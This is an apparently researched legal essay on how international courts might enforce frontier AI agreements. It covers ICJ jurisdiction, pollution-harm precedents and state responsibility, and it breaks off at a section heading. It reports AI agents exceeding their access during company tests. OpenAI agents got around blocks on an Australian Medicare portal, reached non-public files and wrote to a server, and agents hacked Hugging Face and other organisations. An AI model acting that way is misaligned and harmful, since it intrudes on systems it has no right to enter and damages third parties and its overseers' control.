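# International courts and legal action as a tool for enforcing frontier AI agreements

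## What are the international courts, and what is there on AI for them to enforce?

International courts and tribunals decide legal disputes between states. A government that believes another has broken a treaty or a general rule of international law can ask a court for a ruling that binds both, provided both have accepted the court's authority. Governments have brought such cases over atmospheric nuclear tests, whale hunting and smelter fumes that drifted across a border. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, poses a comparable problem because a government may think that work in another country endangers its own population but have no power to inspect or halt that work. Suing the other state would be one peaceful way to try. How far a suit could get depends on what the courts can do and what law, if any, they could apply to AI.

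### The courts and who can appear in them

The UN's main court is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect its fifteen judges for nine-year terms, and it can hear disputes between states on any question of international law. Every UN member is automatically a party to the court's Statute, the treaty that defines its powers, but the court has jurisdiction (the power to decide a case) between two states only if both consent. They can consent to a single case by special agreement. More often, the claimant relies on consent that the other state gave years before, either in a dispute clause (a treaty article that sends disputes about that treaty to a court or tribunal) or in an optional clause declaration (a state's standing acceptance of ICJ jurisdiction, often with exceptions, in disputes with other states that have accepted it).

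The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg has a narrower field. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) created it, and its 21 judges mainly hear disputes about that convention, such as those over fishing, seized ships and pollution of the sea. States that join UNCLOS accept compulsory settlement of most such disputes, so consent is less of an obstacle there than at the ICJ. The tribunal could hear an AI claim only if it had some link to the sea, perhaps because it concerned a data centre on a moored barge. An AI claimant will probably find it more useful to cite the tribunal's past rulings on environmental risk and urgent orders in another court than to bring a case at ITLOS.

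An arbitral tribunal is a panel that the parties to a dispute set up to decide that dispute, under a treaty or a special agreement. Each side normally picks one or two of the arbitrators, and the parties can agree to keep the hearings and evidence confidential. This could matter in an AI case, where the evidence might include the layout of a military data centre or a company's training methods. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague keeps a list of arbitrators and provides staff and rooms for such panels. Despite its name, it has no standing bench of judges.

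None of these bodies could try a claim by one state against the companies that build frontier models. Under Article 34 of the ICJ's Statute, only states may be parties to a case. Other courts have exceptions that do not help here, such as the ITLOS chamber that hears disputes over seabed-mining contracts, to which companies can be parties. The law these courts apply consists mostly of duties that states owe one another, while a company answers to the courts and regulators of the countries where it operates. A claimant therefore has to bring its complaint against a government for allowing or failing to prevent what the company did. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged land in the US state of Washington. The United States brought the case against Canada rather than the smelting company, and the tribunal held Canada responsible.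 An AI case would work the same way. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test run, which Aguirre (2026) cites in *Statement* as a sign that AI companies have lost control of their products. If such agents had broken into another state's government networks, that state could not sue OpenAI at the ICJ and would have to sue the United States instead.

### How a case runs

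A contentious case is a lawsuit between states that ends in a binding ruling. At the ICJ it usually begins with an application, in which the claimant names the defendant state, describes the dispute and gives the basis for jurisdiction. The claimant can ask at any time for provisional measures, which are binding urgent orders that protect the parties' rights until the final judgment. The court takes up these requests before other business. The two sides then exchange written pleadings. A defendant that denies the court's jurisdiction can file an early preliminary objection, which suspends the rest of the case until the judges rule on it, and many cases end at that stage.

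A case that survives goes on to the merits, where the court decides whether the defendant broke the law. After further pleadings and a public hearing, the judges decide by majority vote, and there is no appeal. UN members have promised in Article 94 of the UN Charter to comply. If the defendant does not take part, the court may still rule once it has satisfied itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded. ITLOS and arbitral tribunals follow broadly the same sequence.

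This process is slow. Australia sued Japan over Antarctic whaling in May 2010 and got its judgment in March 2014, even though the case had no separate phase on jurisdiction. A company can train several generations of AI models in that time, so for AI the urgent orders may matter more than the judgment.

Courts can also give an advisory opinion, a non-binding answer to a legal question put by an authorised body. The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the ICJ any legal question, and certain other UN bodies may ask about matters within their own field. Individual states cannot request an opinion. Because an advisory opinion has no defendant, the court does not need the consent of the states whose conduct prompted the question. In July 2025, at the General Assembly's request, the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Later claimants can rely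 on an advisory opinion's reading of the law, even though it is not binding.

### What a court could enforce in December 2026

No treaty in force limits the development of frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it is the EU's own legislation, and a state outside the EU could not take a company's breach of it to the ICJ.

The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Signing alone does not bind a state to carry out a treaty. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By mid-2025, too few had done so. Even in force, it would give a claimant little to work with.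 Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and national defence falls outside it altogether. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which agents break into outside systems might fall within that exception, but a large training run that goes to plan almost certainly would not. Parties are to settle disputes through negotiation or other means of their choosing, with no automatic route to a court.

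China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang was still asking what form it should take. Huang argues for a treaty body with binding safety standards and a way to resolve disputes. States would start with a framework convention and add obligations through later protocols as they came to agree. Military AI would need separate treaties. Under this design, joining the organisation would not in itself cap anyone's training runs, and a court would have no specific cap to enforce until states adopted a protocol that set one.

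That leaves the two states that matter most. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, with a session due in November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government issued its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They match closely: the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and the channel is for "incidents", a word that neither passage defines. (The American version has "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

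US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

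The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and made little progress on AI. Trump told NBC that both men thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Its article contains nothing about the incident channel or a session of the dialogue.

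Bessent claimed more the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But in the same interview he applied the rule first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions". Judges would have to work out which version the presidents had accepted, and none of these accounts includes a joint text that would settle it.

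An informal document can still bind the states that make it. In 1994 the ICJ held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were an international agreement, because they recorded commitments that the two governments had accepted. The bigger problem with the US–China statements is their content. A state can hardly break a promise to exchange views except by refusing to meet, and a channel for undefined incidents lets each side decide that nothing worth reporting has happened.

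### Proposals and positions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, published the most detailed draft of a binding agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members accept a compute cap, a treaty limit on the computation used to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) would be illegal. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times that. Members would also have to keep all but small clusters of AI chips in monitored facilities and stop research that could bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. MIRI's researchers concede that new training methods could weaken the cap and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. A cap would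 suit a court because judges could more easily decide whether a run exceeded a number than whether a programme is dangerous.

Other proposals are looser. Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments in September 2025 to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026, which is now weeks away. Aguirre, who heads the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license AI developers, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous work and shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Governments could do all of that without a treaty or an international court.

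Governments divided publicly at the UN in September 2026. On the 21st, the leaders of twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, joined the President of the European Commission in issuing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Even these governments, the most in favour of controls, did not propose a limit. No permanent member of the Security Council was on the published list.

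The next day Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) contrasts this with other leaders' speeches. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted "responsible pacing" of AI, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, argued for cooperation and strong controls. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for a single set of global principles and standards, which would not necessarily be binding. The later *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), dated 9 November, opens by reaffirming a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe AI rather than by setting a rule.

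Trump agreed to the incident channel with China in the same week as his UN speech, so he seems to object to international control more than to dealing with other governments. That leaves some room for a bilateral agreement, but not much. BigGo Finance reported that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he also said he opposed strong regulations on AI and would not allow them. China has proposed a world organisation and speaks of human control, but it has not signed the September call either.

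A dispute over dangerous AI development could therefore reach a court in two situations. In the first, states have concluded an AI agreement and one party accuses another of breaking it. The agreement then provides the rule and, if it includes a dispute clause, the court's jurisdiction. In the second, which is the current situation, there is no such agreement. The claimant has to rely on customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law, and has to show from some other source that the defendant consented to be sued.

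## What rule would a state break by allowing dangerous AI development?

Without an AI treaty, a claimant would most likely rely on the duty to prevent harm. This customary duty requires a state to use due diligence, roughly reasonable care, to stop activities under its control from causing significant harm to other states. Arbitrators and judges developed it over some eighty years, almost always in disputes about polluted air, land or water. Courts have readily accepted that the duty exists, but claimants have found it much harder to prove a breach unless the defendant skipped a definite step such as an impact assessment.

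### The pollution cases

In the Trail Smelter case, sulphur dioxide from a lead and zinc works about seven miles north of the US border damaged crops and trees down the Columbia River valley. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to let three arbitrators decide about any later damage. Their two awards, published together in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), are the starting point for the law on cross-border pollution.

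The first award, in April 1938, gave the United States $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, $16,000 of it for timber and the rest for other land. The arbitrators rejected the other main claims. They saw no proof that the fumes had hurt livestock or property in the nearby town of Northport, considered local businesses' lost trade too indirect, and refused compensation for the US government's own investigations. They also doubted that they knew enough to set permanent limits on the smelter, so they had two scientists study the valley's air until 1940 with sulphur recorders, balloons and aeroplanes.

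The second award, in March 1941, set out the rule that later courts quote. No state may use its territory, or let others use it, "in such a manner as to cause injury by fumes" in another state, if the case is serious and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The arbitrators found no new damage since October 1937 and awarded no more money, but they capped the smelter's hourly sulphur emissions according to the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air. If the nearest recorder showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavorable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour. In very still air it had to shut down until the reading fell. Both governments received monthly summaries, and after 1942 either could ask a panel of scientists to change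 the rules.

A state bringing a claim over AI would want an order like the one in the Trail Smelter arbitration, which set numerical limits and required instruments to check them and reports to both sides. But the case is a weaker legal precedent than its reputation suggests. Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage in the 1935 convention and did not dispute the general principle. The arbitrators knew of no earlier international ruling on air pollution, so they took their rule largely from US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states.

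The ICJ worded the duty more broadly in its first case. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, killing 44 sailors and injuring 42, according to The Spectator's *Verdict Against Albania* (1949). The International Court of Justice (1949) could not establish who had laid the mines. Britain suggested that two Yugoslav warships had done so with Albania's help, but could not prove it. The judges refused to assume that a state knows of everything that happens in its waters, but they concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield because it had kept such a close watch on that coast.

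In the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters, by eleven votes to five according to the official summary. The court later ordered Albania to pay compensation. The UN Environment Programme's digest of the case lists the grounds for the duty to warn, which include considerations of humanity, freedom of shipping, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. That last obligation is not specific to the environment, so lawyers who want to extend the duty to AI tend to go back to it, but it covers only uses the state knows about.

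The next important case was mostly about procedure. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on its border river with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required each country to inform a joint river commission of such projects, notify the other country and negotiate before going ahead. Uruguay issued the first permits without informing the commission and let building start before negotiations ended. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, reports that the judges voted thirteen to one against Uruguay on these procedural breaches. They ruled for Uruguay on the substance by eleven votes to three, because they found no conclusive evidence that it had been careless or that the one completed mill had harmed the river.

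Argentina had already failed to get an urgent order stopping construction when it asked the court to have the mill dismantled. The judges refused, holding that their declaration of a breach was remedy enough, and they also denied compensation. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice’s Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the court's distinction between procedure and substance artificial and say it led the court to rule out compensation. They have a point, since Uruguay skipped the required talks and still kept its mill. More usefully for other cases, the court held that international law may now require an environmental impact assessment before any industrial project that could do significant harm across a border, even if no treaty does.

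Costa Rica lost on that ground five years later. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) describes two linked cases about the San Juan River. Costa Rica accused Nicaragua of occupying its territory and dredging the river unlawfully, and Nicaragua complained about a road Costa Rica had built along the bank. The International Court of Justice (2015) held that Costa Rica should have assessed the road's environmental impact before building it. The court found that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's rights in other ways, but that neither country had broken a substantive environmental duty.

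The 2015 judgment also set out the order of a state's duties. A state planning an activity must first find out whether the activity risks significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment, and if the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the neighbour. The court found that Nicaragua's dredging did not pose enough risk to require a full assessment, and a government accused over an AI programme would want the same finding.

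Ecuador may have done best of all by settling before judgment. It sued Colombia in March 2008, alleging that herbicide from planes spraying suspected coca fields was drifting over the border and harming people, crops and animals. The two governments settled on 9 September 2013. Business Wire's *Ecuador Wins Favorable Settlement from Colombia*, a release that gives Ecuador's side, says this was on the eve of the final hearings and calls the deal a complete victory.

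The International Court of Justice's *Aerial Herbicide Spraying (Ecuador v. Colombia)* (2013), the order that closed the case, lists the main terms of the settlement. They include a no-spray zone, a joint commission to check for drift, operating rules for the flights and a procedure for further disputes. The zone was ten kilometres wide at first and could shrink to five and then two if studies found no harm in Ecuador, which worried farmers there, according to Global Issues' *Ecuador-Colombia Settlement Won’t End Spraying* (2013). Colombia also paid $15 million, according to de Rivaz's *Colombia pays Ecuador $15 million for damages from aerial spraying* (2013). The judges never ruled on Ecuador's claims, so the case adds almost nothing to the law, but it suggests that a suit that survives for five years can get a claimant more than the court would have ordered.

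### What the climate opinions added

Each of these disputes involved a particular smelter, mill or plane. Climate change has no single source, and some governments told the International Court of Justice (ICJ) that the duty to prevent harm therefore did not apply to it. The ICJ rejected this argument in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. It relied repeatedly on an opinion that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave on 21 May 2024 about the effects of greenhouse gases on the sea.

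Both courts described the required diligence as stringent. ITLOS said a state needs laws, procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and must monitor them closely enough that they work. States with more money and expertise must do more. If the same reasoning applied to AI, the United States and China would face the most demanding standard. But the ICJ was strict because it regarded the risk to the climate as "indisputably established", mainly on the strength of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries governments approve line by line. There is no comparable agreed account of the risk from frontier AI. The UN has set up a scientific panel of forty experts on AI, whose assessments might in time help provide one.

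ITLOS held that states must take into account that activities which look insignificant alone may have significant effects together. The ICJ added that a risk can trigger the duty even when each state's contribution to it is hard to determine, and that an injured state may pursue one contributor without suing all of them. In a race between AI developers in different countries, a government therefore could not defend itself simply by saying that rival laboratories abroad were just as reckless. Its share of the damage would be harder to work out, though, because nobody keeps an inventory of AI risk by country as scientists do for emissions.

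The ICJ also said that, where risks are uncertain, a state fails in its diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks," a phrase from an earlier ITLOS opinion on seabed mining. A state with the means must actively seek scientific information, and the standard of diligence can rise as knowledge improves. Non-binding standards can also count in deciding what diligence requires, so the September 2026 call for mandatory testing could carry some legal weight one day, even though neither the United States nor China signed it.

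### What a claimant would have to show

A claim under this duty requires that the activity carried a risk of significant harm, that the defendant could have foreseen it, that the activity was under the defendant's jurisdiction or control, and that the defendant failed to take due care.

Judges weigh the probability and severity of the harm together, so a fairly unlikely catastrophe might qualify where an equally unlikely nuisance would not. The harm does not need to have happened yet. The ICJ also held that courts should decide objectively whether a risk exists, so a government cannot settle the matter by announcing that its programme is safe.

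Foreseeability depends on what the government knew, or could have known with reasonable effort, at the time. Control is usually easy to establish, since a state has jurisdiction over companies and data centres on its territory. It is harder to establish when a company from one country trains a model in another, because both governments might owe the duty. It is harder still when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anybody can then run the model anywhere.

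Most of the dispute would be over the last part, lack of due care. The duty is one of conduct, meaning a state must "employ all means reasonably available" to prevent the harm but does not guarantee success, so a terrible accident does not by itself prove a breach. A state can also breach the duty without any accident. The claimant must show that the breach caused particular damage only if it wants compensation.

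A claimant can allege that the defendant failed to assess the risk, failed to regulate the activity and enforce the rules, or failed to notify and consult the states in danger. Past cases suggest that claims about assessment and notice are more likely to succeed. Uruguay lost over notice and Costa Rica lost over an assessment it never made, because a court can check fairly easily whether a government has done these things. Judges are much more likely to defer to a government on whether its regulations are good enough. In an AI case, it would probably be wise to start by asking which authority, if any, had assessed the danger to other countries before a company began its training run.

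### Why the state answers for its own failure

International law seldom treats the conduct of a national AI champion as the conduct of its government. The usual reference is a set of articles completed in 2001 by the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts. Under those articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, of bodies that exercise governmental powers, and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Owning shares in a company or buying its products does not meet any of these tests.

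The threshold for control is high. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it declined to attribute their violations to the United States because nobody had proved that the US government effectively controlled the operations in question. A defence contract with an AI company is therefore very unlikely to be enough. This would change if a government ran the programme itself or ordered a company to break into a foreign network.

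A claimant can avoid having to attribute a company's conduct to the state by complaining about the government's own inaction. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the initial attack was not Iran's act, but that Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy. The militants' conduct became Iran's once its leaders had endorsed the occupation. The court applied the same logic to private emitters in 2025. A state may be responsible for not passing or enforcing rules that would have limited a company's emissions, so the question of attributing the company's conduct "does not arise". The Trail Smelter arbitrators used looser language when they made Canada responsible for what the smelter did, but Canada had agreed to that in advance.

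If a laboratory in the United States or China lost control of an AI model, that country's breach would be its failure to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. The claimant would have to say which steps the country should have taken.

### Does the duty cover more than pollution?

Every ruling since 1949 that found a breach of this duty, or spelled out what it requires, concerned the environment, and the ICJ now describes it as a duty to prevent significant harm "to the environment". The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities with physical consequences, which excludes, for example, interest-rate decisions that hurt a neighbour's economy. Without such a limit, states could be taken to court over almost any national policy.

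States disagree about whether the duty of due diligence covers computer intrusions, which may have no physical consequences. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The Netherlands and Japan regard cyber due diligence as a legal obligation. The British government argued in 2021 that state practice did not yet support such a rule, and the United States has not endorsed one as binding. That disagreement is a serious obstacle to any customary-law claim based on hacking alone.

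People who favour a wide reading can point to Corfu Channel, which was about mines. The Trail arbitrators also relied on a general duty to protect other states from injurious acts by private individuals, citing a Swiss case in which the canton of Soleure sued its neighbour Argovia over a shooting range that endangered its territory. The Swiss court first stopped the shooting, then allowed it again after some safety improvements, holding that Soleure could not demand the removal of every danger. The case is a good analogy for AI, but it helps both sides, because danger alone was enough for the court to step in and the range could reopen once reasonable precautions were in place.

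Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. This duty would extend to cases where an agent malfunctions. The article concedes that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, whereas an agent may do something nobody predicted.

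The failure-to-regulate argument deals with the first difficulty. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, offers a useful answer to the second. He argues that if a state deploys an AI cyber tool without adequate testing or supervision, the law should treat harm from predictable kinds of behaviour as foreseeable, even if nobody foresaw the particular event. He is writing about governments' own tools, but the point also applies to regulators, who can know that agents sometimes get round restrictions without knowing which system an agent will enter next.

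Loss of control of a very capable AI system fits the traditional rule better than a minor hack does. If such a system helped to spread a disease or disabled hospitals and power grids, people would die, and the harm would satisfy even the Commission's physical-consequences test. The parties would then dispute probability. The defendant would argue that nobody has shown how likely such an event is, and the claimant would reply that plausible indications of risk are enough when the possible harm is this large.

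Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, instead base a duty to regulate AI on the precautionary principle and human rights law. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delay where serious or irreversible harm is possible. They argue that it has become a general principle of international law and now extends to threats to humanity's existence. Human rights law obliges states to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it. They conclude that the two together require states to regulate AI now, even though experts disagree about the odds of extinction.

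One weak point in Druzin and colleagues' argument is how much risk it requires before a state must act. They rely on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", but that is also true of many technologies that nobody thinks states must restrict. Their better evidence is a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, which looks more like a plausible indication of risk. The legal status of precaution is also less settled than their argument needs. In 2025 the ICJ used precaution as a guide to what due diligence requires and did not treat it as a separate duty that a state could break.

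A state's duty to protect life may not extend beyond its borders. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, covers people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The United States has long read this as excluding people abroad, and China has signed the covenant but never ratified it. The territorial objection is weaker for extinction risks, because an AI disaster on that scale would also kill the developer state's own population, whom it has to protect. The right to life may therefore support a duty to regulate the most extreme risks but give little help to a foreign government complaining of a lesser harm.

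### The Australian breach

An incident in Australia in 2026 is the closest so far to a real case. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026), the company had been running an internal test that involved finding figures on Australian medicine spending. OpenAI discovered the intrusion 54 days later, on 11 August. It told the Australian government after another 30 days, on 10 September, through a general public inbox.

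Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. According to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), he said the agent kept meeting blocks and found a way around them, reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said the agent had reached information that included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

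*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information, whereas Albanese called its contents non-sensitive. Smalley and Greig agree that no individual's medical records were accessed, and add that OpenAI's agents also breached the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. OpenAI apologised on 29 September. It said it had waited so that it could give a full account, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

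Suppose Australia sued the United States over this and a court could hear the case. US control over the test would be the easiest point to prove, because OpenAI is an American company that was running its own test, and Washington can regulate how it runs such tests. If Australia complained about the lack of regulation rather than the hack itself, it would not need to show that any US official knew of the test or approved it.

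Significant harm would be much harder to prove. The agent saw statistics and file names, and Australia's main expense was the time officials spent finding out what had happened. Stone asked for the total, and nobody could give him one. The Trail arbitrators refused to compensate the United States for the same kind of expense, but they were only interpreting the wording of one convention.

Australia would do better to base its claim on OpenAI's practice of running agents on the live internet than on this one episode. The agents got past other people's security, and the company took nearly eight weeks to notice. The same behaviour in a hospital's network could injure patients, and the duty applies to a risk before anyone is hurt. That is a respectable argument, but Australia would need expert evidence that such an outcome was reasonably likely, and the harmless result in June would count against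 it.

Foreseeability depends a good deal on the date. The agent entered the portal on 18 June, before the Hugging Face break-in and before Anthropic disclosed in July that its own agents had compromised at least three organisations. Stone cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, and that their warnings went unheeded. This is good evidence about OpenAI but weak evidence of what the US government knew. Australia could argue that a government with so much expertise should have asked. Its case over a similar breach today would be much stronger, because OpenAI's agents also tried to get into US government websites over the summer and Washington could hardly claim that it didn't foresee another breach.

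Failure to regulate is probably the most promising part of the claim. The main US federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, targets people who intend to gain unauthorised access, and OpenAI says it never intended what its models did. California requires large developers to report some critical safety incidents, but it covers loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, which this breach did not. Stone wants a legal duty to disclose such incidents, which suggests that nothing in US law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner.

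President Trump's stated opposition to strong AI regulation would also help Australia, because it makes the regulatory gap look deliberate. The United States would answer that the duty lets each government choose its own methods, and that few other governments were policing AI companies' internal tests in June 2026 either. Judges might well accept those arguments. Australia could narrow the issue by asking whether any US authority had ever assessed the risk that these tests posed to other countries. If none had, Australia's claim would begin to resemble the one that succeeded against Costa Rica.

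The 84 days without a warning may be the complaint that sounds worst in public, but it is one of the weakest in law. OpenAI's silence does not count as the US government's. Albania had to warn the British ships because it knew about the mines, whereas accounts of the breach so far show only that the company knew about the agent. States have also had to consult their neighbours about planned industrial projects, but an ordinary internal test does not look much like one.

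Australia could still use Corfu Channel before suing anyone. In that case, the International Court of Justice held that a state may have to explain an unlawful act that took place on its territory, and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. If Australia formally asked the United States what OpenAI was testing and the United States replied that it did not know, that reply would be useful evidence of a failure to regulate.

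All of this assumes that the duty covers computer intrusions. Australia's published position on international law in cyberspace is that a state should take reasonable steps to stop a wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to stop it. The United States could cite this position and say that it was not aware. Australia would then have to argue for a broader rule than the one it has endorsed, and other countries could use that rule to bring claims over what Australian companies' agents do abroad.

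## Could a court hear a case against a leading AI state?

Australia could not currently take the United States to the ICJ over the Medicare portal. Australia has accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, but the United States withdrew its acceptance in 1985 after Nicaragua sued it, and no treaty between the two countries clearly covers such a dispute. A country suing China would have the same problem. Some smaller AI powers and some countries that supply the industry are easier to sue.

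### Consent to a single case

The simplest way to bring a case is by special agreement, in which two governments sign a document that states the question and names the court. Governments mostly do this for disputes over borders and fishing zones, where both sides want an answer and could accept losing.

One old precedent looks a lot like an AI case. During the American Civil War, private British shipyards built warships, including the *Alabama*, that the Confederacy used to attack Union merchant ships. In a treaty of 1871, Britain agreed to let five arbitrators in Geneva decide whether it had used due diligence to stop the shipbuilders. In 1872 they ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million. One reason Britain agreed was that it had the world's largest navy and merchant fleet and did not want neutral countries building raiders for its enemies in a later war. The United States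 or China would probably need a similar motive to accept arbitration, such as fear that the other's AI agents would harm it as its own agents had harmed third countries.

A claimant can also file first and ask for consent afterwards. Under the ICJ's rules, the court sends the application to the other government and takes no further step unless that government agrees. France has agreed twice, in cases that the Republic of the Congo and Djibouti brought in the 2000s. The United States did not agree when Argentina filed a case in 2014 over Argentina's sovereign debt. Filing costs little, though, so a government that mainly wanted publicity might still think it worthwhile.

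### Standing acceptance

The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists 74 states with an optional clause declaration in mid-2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Court of Justice* adds Iceland, which joined them in February 2026. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among these states.

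A party to UNCLOS can opt out of the treaty's compulsory procedures for disputes over sea boundaries and historic bays, disputes over military activities and some law enforcement at sea, and disputes the Security Council is dealing with. The table combines the declarations at the ICJ with the UNCLOS opt-outs in ITLOS's *Declarations made by States Parties under article 298* and the membership dates in the United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention*.

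| State | ICJ optional clause | Exceptions most relevant to AI | UNCLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None; gave notice of withdrawal in 1985 | – | Not a party |
| China | None; in 1972 Beijing disowned the previous government's 1946 declaration | – | Party since 1996; all three opt-outs |
| United Kingdom | Declaration of 2017 | Disputes with present or former Commonwealth members; disputes related to nuclear weapons; claims without six months' written notice | Party since 1997; opts out on military and law-enforcement activities and Security Council matters |
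| France | None; withdrew in 1974 | – | Party since 1996; all three opt-outs |
| Germany | Declaration of 2008 | Armed forces abroad; military use of German territory | Party since 1994; no opt-outs |
| Canada | Declaration of 2023 | Disputes with Commonwealth members; matters of domestic jurisdiction; claims without six months' written notice | Party since 2003; all three opt-outs |
| Japan | Declaration of 2015 | None specific to AI (the main addition in 2015 concerned marine life) | Party since 1996; no opt-outs |
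| India | Declaration of 2019 | Disputes with present or former Commonwealth members; national security and defence; most disputes under multilateral treaties | Party since 1995; no opt-outs |
| Netherlands | Declaration of 2017 | Only events more than a hundred years old | Party since 1996; no opt-outs |
| South Korea | None | – | Party since 1996; all three opt-outs |
| Singapore | None | – | Party since 1994; opts out on boundaries only |
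| United Arab Emirates | None | – | Not a party |

The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is the most exposed of the countries with a leading laboratory. Its declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction excludes disputes with current and former Commonwealth members. Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Singapore and Ireland, a former member, therefore could not rely on it, but Japan, Germany or Mexico could.

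Many of these declarations also exclude claimants that accepted the court's jurisdiction less than twelve months before suing. A government that may want to sue over AI would therefore do well to make its declaration now. The exceptions it includes also matter, because acceptance is reciprocal and a defendant can rely on the claimant's exceptions as well as its own. Poland, Romania and Slovakia, for example, all exclude disputes about environmental protection. If Poland sued Germany for breaching the duty to prevent harm, which the ICJ now describes in environmental terms, Germany could argue that Poland's own exception barred the case.

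### The Marshall Islands cases

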